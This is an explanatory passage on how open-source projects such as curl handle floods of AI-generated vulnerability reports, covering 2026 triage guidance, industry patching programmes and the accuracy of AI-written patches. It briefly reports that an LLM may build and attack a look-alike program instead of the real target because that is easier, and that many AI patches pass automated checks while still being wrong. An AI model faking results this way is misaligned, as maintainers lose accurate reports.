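For all his complaints, Stenberg thinks the reports are making curl better. AI tools whose findings the team asked for led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year. Reports from outside have helped too. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would need many conditions to hold at once, but Stenberg still rated the flaw as high severity, curl's first since October 2023. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks.

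Most AI findings matter much less than that one. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had joined voluntarily, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged that 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labelled far too many things as vulnerabilities. The project had also become stricter about what counts as one. Many reports described situations that no user had run into, and he was considering leaving the scheme if the findings stayed this trivial.

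Even so, a project can't safely ignore the reports, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. Stenberg worried in April that attackers would find the flaws before projects had time to fix them all. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, agrees that attackers can use their own models, but suspects they have the same triage bottleneck as defenders. That would help defenders, but an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, while a maintainer has to deal with all of them.

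Duplicate reports may at least show which flaws are easiest to find. In a May 2026 argument on the Openwall mailing list, a company called ROI AI doubted that duplicates were common but said that any that did occur would be a good guide to priorities. Bachmeyer (2026), who suspected that he was arguing with a marketing bot, partly agreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He replied that a flaw several people have found is already close to public, so the project may do better to drop the embargo and fix it faster.

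Torvalds went further, saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list therefore wastes everyone's time (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). Secrecy probably also adds to the duplication, since reporters can't see what others have sent in. But a single AI-assisted report is much weaker evidence that a flaw is easy to find than two independent ones, and curl kept the details of Tong's flaw private until the fix was out. curl's policy of using severity to decide whether to handle a bug privately seems safer for users than going by how someone found it, although it gives attackers slightly longer to use the lesser flaws.

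Frequent duplicates could also mean that the supply of easy findings is running low. Tarreau hoped something like this was happening. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reply on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) quotes him as suspecting that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and so clearing a long backlog. In October, Stenberg saw no sign of that and expected the flood of reports to continue for at least several more months. Each time curl announced a fix, people used their models to look for similar mistakes or anything the fix had missed, which led to new reports.

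## How should an AI finding be checked and handed to a project?

Arasaratnam learned at banks how to get engineers to take on security work. In his August 2024 interview with Security Boulevard, he said that engineers won't use tools they don't want, so a tool has to offer them "some kind of win". His example was an encryption library he had worked on for JPMorgan's Java developers, which had only two methods, encrypt and decrypt. Developers adopted it quickly because they no longer had to manage keys, choose ciphers or worry about failing an audit. He said the best security comes from easy tools that spare developers the intricate decisions, rather than from "clipboards and checklists".

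In his farewell interview with OpenSSF, he advised would-be volunteers to "do a little bit of digging" first and find a topic that interested them, rather than turn up and ask how they could help. When discussing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, he said that both sides had to engage and compromise. He thought the same applied between open-source communities, foundations and companies.

None of these remarks was about bug reports, and he gave no advice on triaging automated findings in either interview. Applying them to AI reports is therefore an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A maintainer gains more from a report with a working proof of concept and a tested fix than from a claim alone, and the digging he mentioned would mean finding out what the project counts as a vulnerability.

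### What happened to the contest's real bugs

OpenSSF had to arrange for projects to be told about the real bugs found in AIxCC. It brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which chose the security firm Ada Logics to prove each bug was real before any maintainer was told. Woeste says in *Hack to the Future*, an account from OSTIF's side, that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues after several rounds of testing with the teams and organisers. In several cases the maintainers also received a patch written by one of the AIxCC systems.

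By Woeste's account, all 27 candidates could be reproduced. But some had disappeared because the projects had since changed the code, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one that the project hadn't yet fixed. A reproducible bug also isn't always a vulnerability. Other candidates fell outside the project's threat model, its description of the attacks and failures it tries to guard against. For example, Apache POI, a Java library for handling Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so a file that merely causes an exception doesn't count as a security problem.

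Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 dropped out for such reasons. Her list of affected projects has six names, while Zhang and colleagues found real bugs in ten projects. The four she doesn't list, PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark, account for 15 of the 25 bugs they counted. If she listed only the projects where a finding still mattered for security, more than half of the bugs no longer did. But she may simply have left some projects out.

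She also doesn't explain why her total is higher than the 18 real bugs announced at the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* included a note that more information would follow once disclosure was complete, so 18 was probably an early count. Totals like these also depend on whether people count similar crashes as one bug or several.

The projects gave feedback on the process, but Woeste doesn't report what they said. Some had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived, probably because the contest teams had already sent them new fuzzing harnesses, which found the same bugs before Ada Logics finished its checks. Woeste concludes that the systems might do better if they checked their own findings against each project's documentation.

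The teams have since reported many more bugs. Fuzzing Brain's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them, and 36 have a patch. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, of which nine are fixed and eight more are confirmed. Maintainers have so far confirmed just under 70% of each team's findings, compared with about 15% of the reports curl gets from the public. Differences in what projects accept may explain part of the gap.

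On OpenSSF's podcast in February 2026, Diecks said some projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Others suggested opening an issue instead, explaining how the team had found the bug and attaching the patch for the project to consider. That is more polite, but issues are usually public, so a serious vulnerability needs to be reported privately. The CUPS maintainers were happy with the bug reports, patches and extra harnesses they received.

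### The 2026 guidance

Two guides from 2026 describe how to handle AI findings. CNCF, a foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, published one in April. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) followed in May, published jointly by OpenSSF and CNCF. Neither sets out a single sequence of steps, but together they cover the whole process from finding to report.

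The finder first reproduces the flaw in the real software and writes a proof of concept. CNCF has received some that didn't compile and others that tested one piece of code in isolation without running the application. An LLM may also write a program resembling the target and attack that instead, because it's easier. CNCF takes this as a hint that the real application isn't vulnerable. If an LLM refuses to write an exploit, the finder has to write it. Reports without a proof of concept get low priority.

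Next, the finder looks for duplicates. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that other people are probably examining the same code, and that the project may already be working on a fix. An outsider can't see private reports, so only the project can finish this check. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls this check the easiest part of triage to automate, since even simple AI tools are good at comparing a new report with open ones, especially when given the affected lines of code.

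Severity depends on the project's own threat model. If a program already needs root access (full control of the machine), its ability to take privileged actions isn't a vulnerability. Trail of Bits found that LLMs rated everything as critical unless told otherwise. The LLMs produced far fewer false positives for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, once they could consult its security documentation. CNCF says a finder who disagrees with a project's threat model should start a discussion about it rather than report an issue that the threat model excludes.

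The finder then drafts a fix, tests it and adds test cases so the bug can't return unnoticed. Aniszczyk and colleagues say fixes matter more than findings, and that even a draft the project never merges can save a maintainer hours. CNCF also asks for a fix, but notes that maintainers know the code better and may get a better patch from an LLM themselves.

A person has to review and take responsibility for the finding, the proof of concept and the patch before anything goes to the project. CNCF tells finders not to automate filing reports. It says that if a flaw isn't worth the finder's time to follow up, it probably isn't worth the maintainer's time either. Aniszczyk and colleagues also want finders to say how they used AI, and to accept that some projects refuse AI-written code or analysis.

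The finder then sends the report privately, because attackers could also use the proof of concept. The project's own rules take priority, though, so someone who finds a low-severity flaw in curl should now report it publicly.

This advice is sensible, but it is largely a checklist, and the people who send the worst reports are probably the least likely to read it. Maintainers can partly get around that by putting their threat model where AI tools will find it. Trail of Bits got its most consistent results from files such as AGENTS.md, which tell AI agents which documentation to consult. An agent can then discard a bad finding even if the person running it has never heard of a threat model, which makes this approach closer to the JPMorgan library than to a checklist.

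### Who pays for the checking?

The guidance puts most of the work on the finder, which seems fair because the finder chose to look and has the tools. But a project can't rely on every finder to do it.

CNCF suggests that projects use AI for some of their own triage. A maintainer can give an LLM the threat model and a report and ask which parts of the threat model, if any, the flaw compromises. Reports that pass this check go on to a full attempt at reproduction. Using an LLM this way costs money. It also means sharing an unpublished vulnerability with the LLM's provider, so CNCF tells projects to think carefully about which providers they trust. It asks companies to help by funding tools and triage services and by giving expert employees time to work on open source.

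In the summer of 2026, several large companies and the Linux Foundation began programmes that take on some of the work.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI provides the models and Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up, provides the engineers. Selected projects get a week of an engineer's time, which starts with a conversation about what the maintainers need. The engineers reproduce the findings, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write patches. OpenAI says the engineers manually review every security issue before a maintainer sees it, because its models still produce many false positives.

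In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 patches. Trail of Bits later listed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. It had written patches for 679 of them and listed the other 1,376 as awaiting a patch. Projects had merged 472 patches, or 23% of the total reported. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Trail of Bits describes the total as "potential bugs" and includes reports closed during triage. Still, finding bugs has clearly outpaced fixing them, even with professional engineers doing much of the work.

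Trail of Bits also publishes comments from maintainers, though it presumably chose the more favorable ones. One maintainer said that the findings were all correct and realistic about the threat, whereas other AI-generated reports were usually right that there was a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Another had received many accurate findings and expected to take a while to get through them.

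Google's programme starts with bugs that a fuzzer has already triggered, so there are few false alarms. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in July that some OSS-Fuzz reports would come with a patch from CodeMender, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the cause of the crash, writes a fix and checks that the software still works. For now it handles only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects that already use OSS-Fuzz. These projects get the patches automatically unless they opt out, but Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Google engineers review the patches during the beta, a step Kilian and Ingram describe as temporary. They give no figures for how many patches projects accept.

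The Linux Foundation's Project Akrites is mainly an attempt at coordination. Linux Foundation (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase and OpenAI among its backers, with seed funding from Alpha-Omega. A shared response team is meant to collect findings, merge duplicates, prepare fixes and coordinate disclosure. This could especially help with duplicates, because one team can compare reports from finders who don't see each other's. Perron (2026), who directs the team, said on the Openwall mailing list that Akrites would by default validate each finding and have a patch ready before disclosing it. The team was still being formed in August.

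Akrites worries some people in open source. One critic on the list had heard that it would publish its own fixed version of any project that didn't patch fast enough. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in *Re* that Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" only for critical packages with no active maintainer. The announcement should define "active" but doesn't. The attackers behind the XZ backdoor gained access to the project partly by complaining that its maintainer was slow, so projects have good reason to ask who would decide that a maintainer was no longer active.

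These programmes probably won't reach most small projects soon. Akrites and Patch the Planet concentrate on critical software, while Google's patches go only to projects that already have fuzzing harnesses. A volunteer who maintains an obscure library alone may still have to do all the checking.

### Is a generated patch worth having?

A patch is one more thing to review, and it may be wrong. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that took more work to triage and review than they were worth.

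In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on the 63 planted flaws with ten combinations of agents and models from February 2026, again checking the patches by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the original test. But about 20% of its patches that passed every automated check were still wrong, as were about 40% of those from the weakest combination, which correctly fixed about 36 flaws.

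By those percentages, about 56 patches from the best combination passed the checks, compared with about 60 from the weakest. A maintainer who looked only at the test results would have had no reason to prefer the best combination.

The most common mistake among the 145 wrong patches was to change what the program normally does. Others stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the real error was a miscalculated size. In a Wireshark flaw, many agents wrote patches that still relied on a packet length that an attacker could control. In a flaw based on Log4j, many restricted a dangerous lookup feature to approved protocols when they should have disabled it. Fixes like these can look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the code well.

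Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, and newer models have since come out, so the error rate is probably lower now. Comparing and checking patches can also catch more mistakes before a maintainer sees them. When Team Atlanta had an LLM choose among patches from several agents, the result was usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were generally enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate AIxCC teams used checks such as trying several triggering inputs, fuzzing the patched program or having an LLM criticise the patch, but wrong patches were still common.

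Patch the Planet offers the best evidence from real projects, though it can't settle the question. Maintainers had merged about 70% of the patches its engineers wrote, and the rest were still open. Trail of Bits doesn't list rejected patches separately or count how many the maintainers rewrote. One maintainer it quotes said the patches needed only minor tweaks. Because experienced engineers wrote these patches, they don't show how projects would respond to patches straight from an LLM.

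Maintainers may not need a patch if the report is good enough. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Few volunteer projects can move that fast, so a draft patch is still worth attaching, as long as the maintainers are free to ignore it. If the patch is wrong, they can still use the proof of concept to test their own fix.
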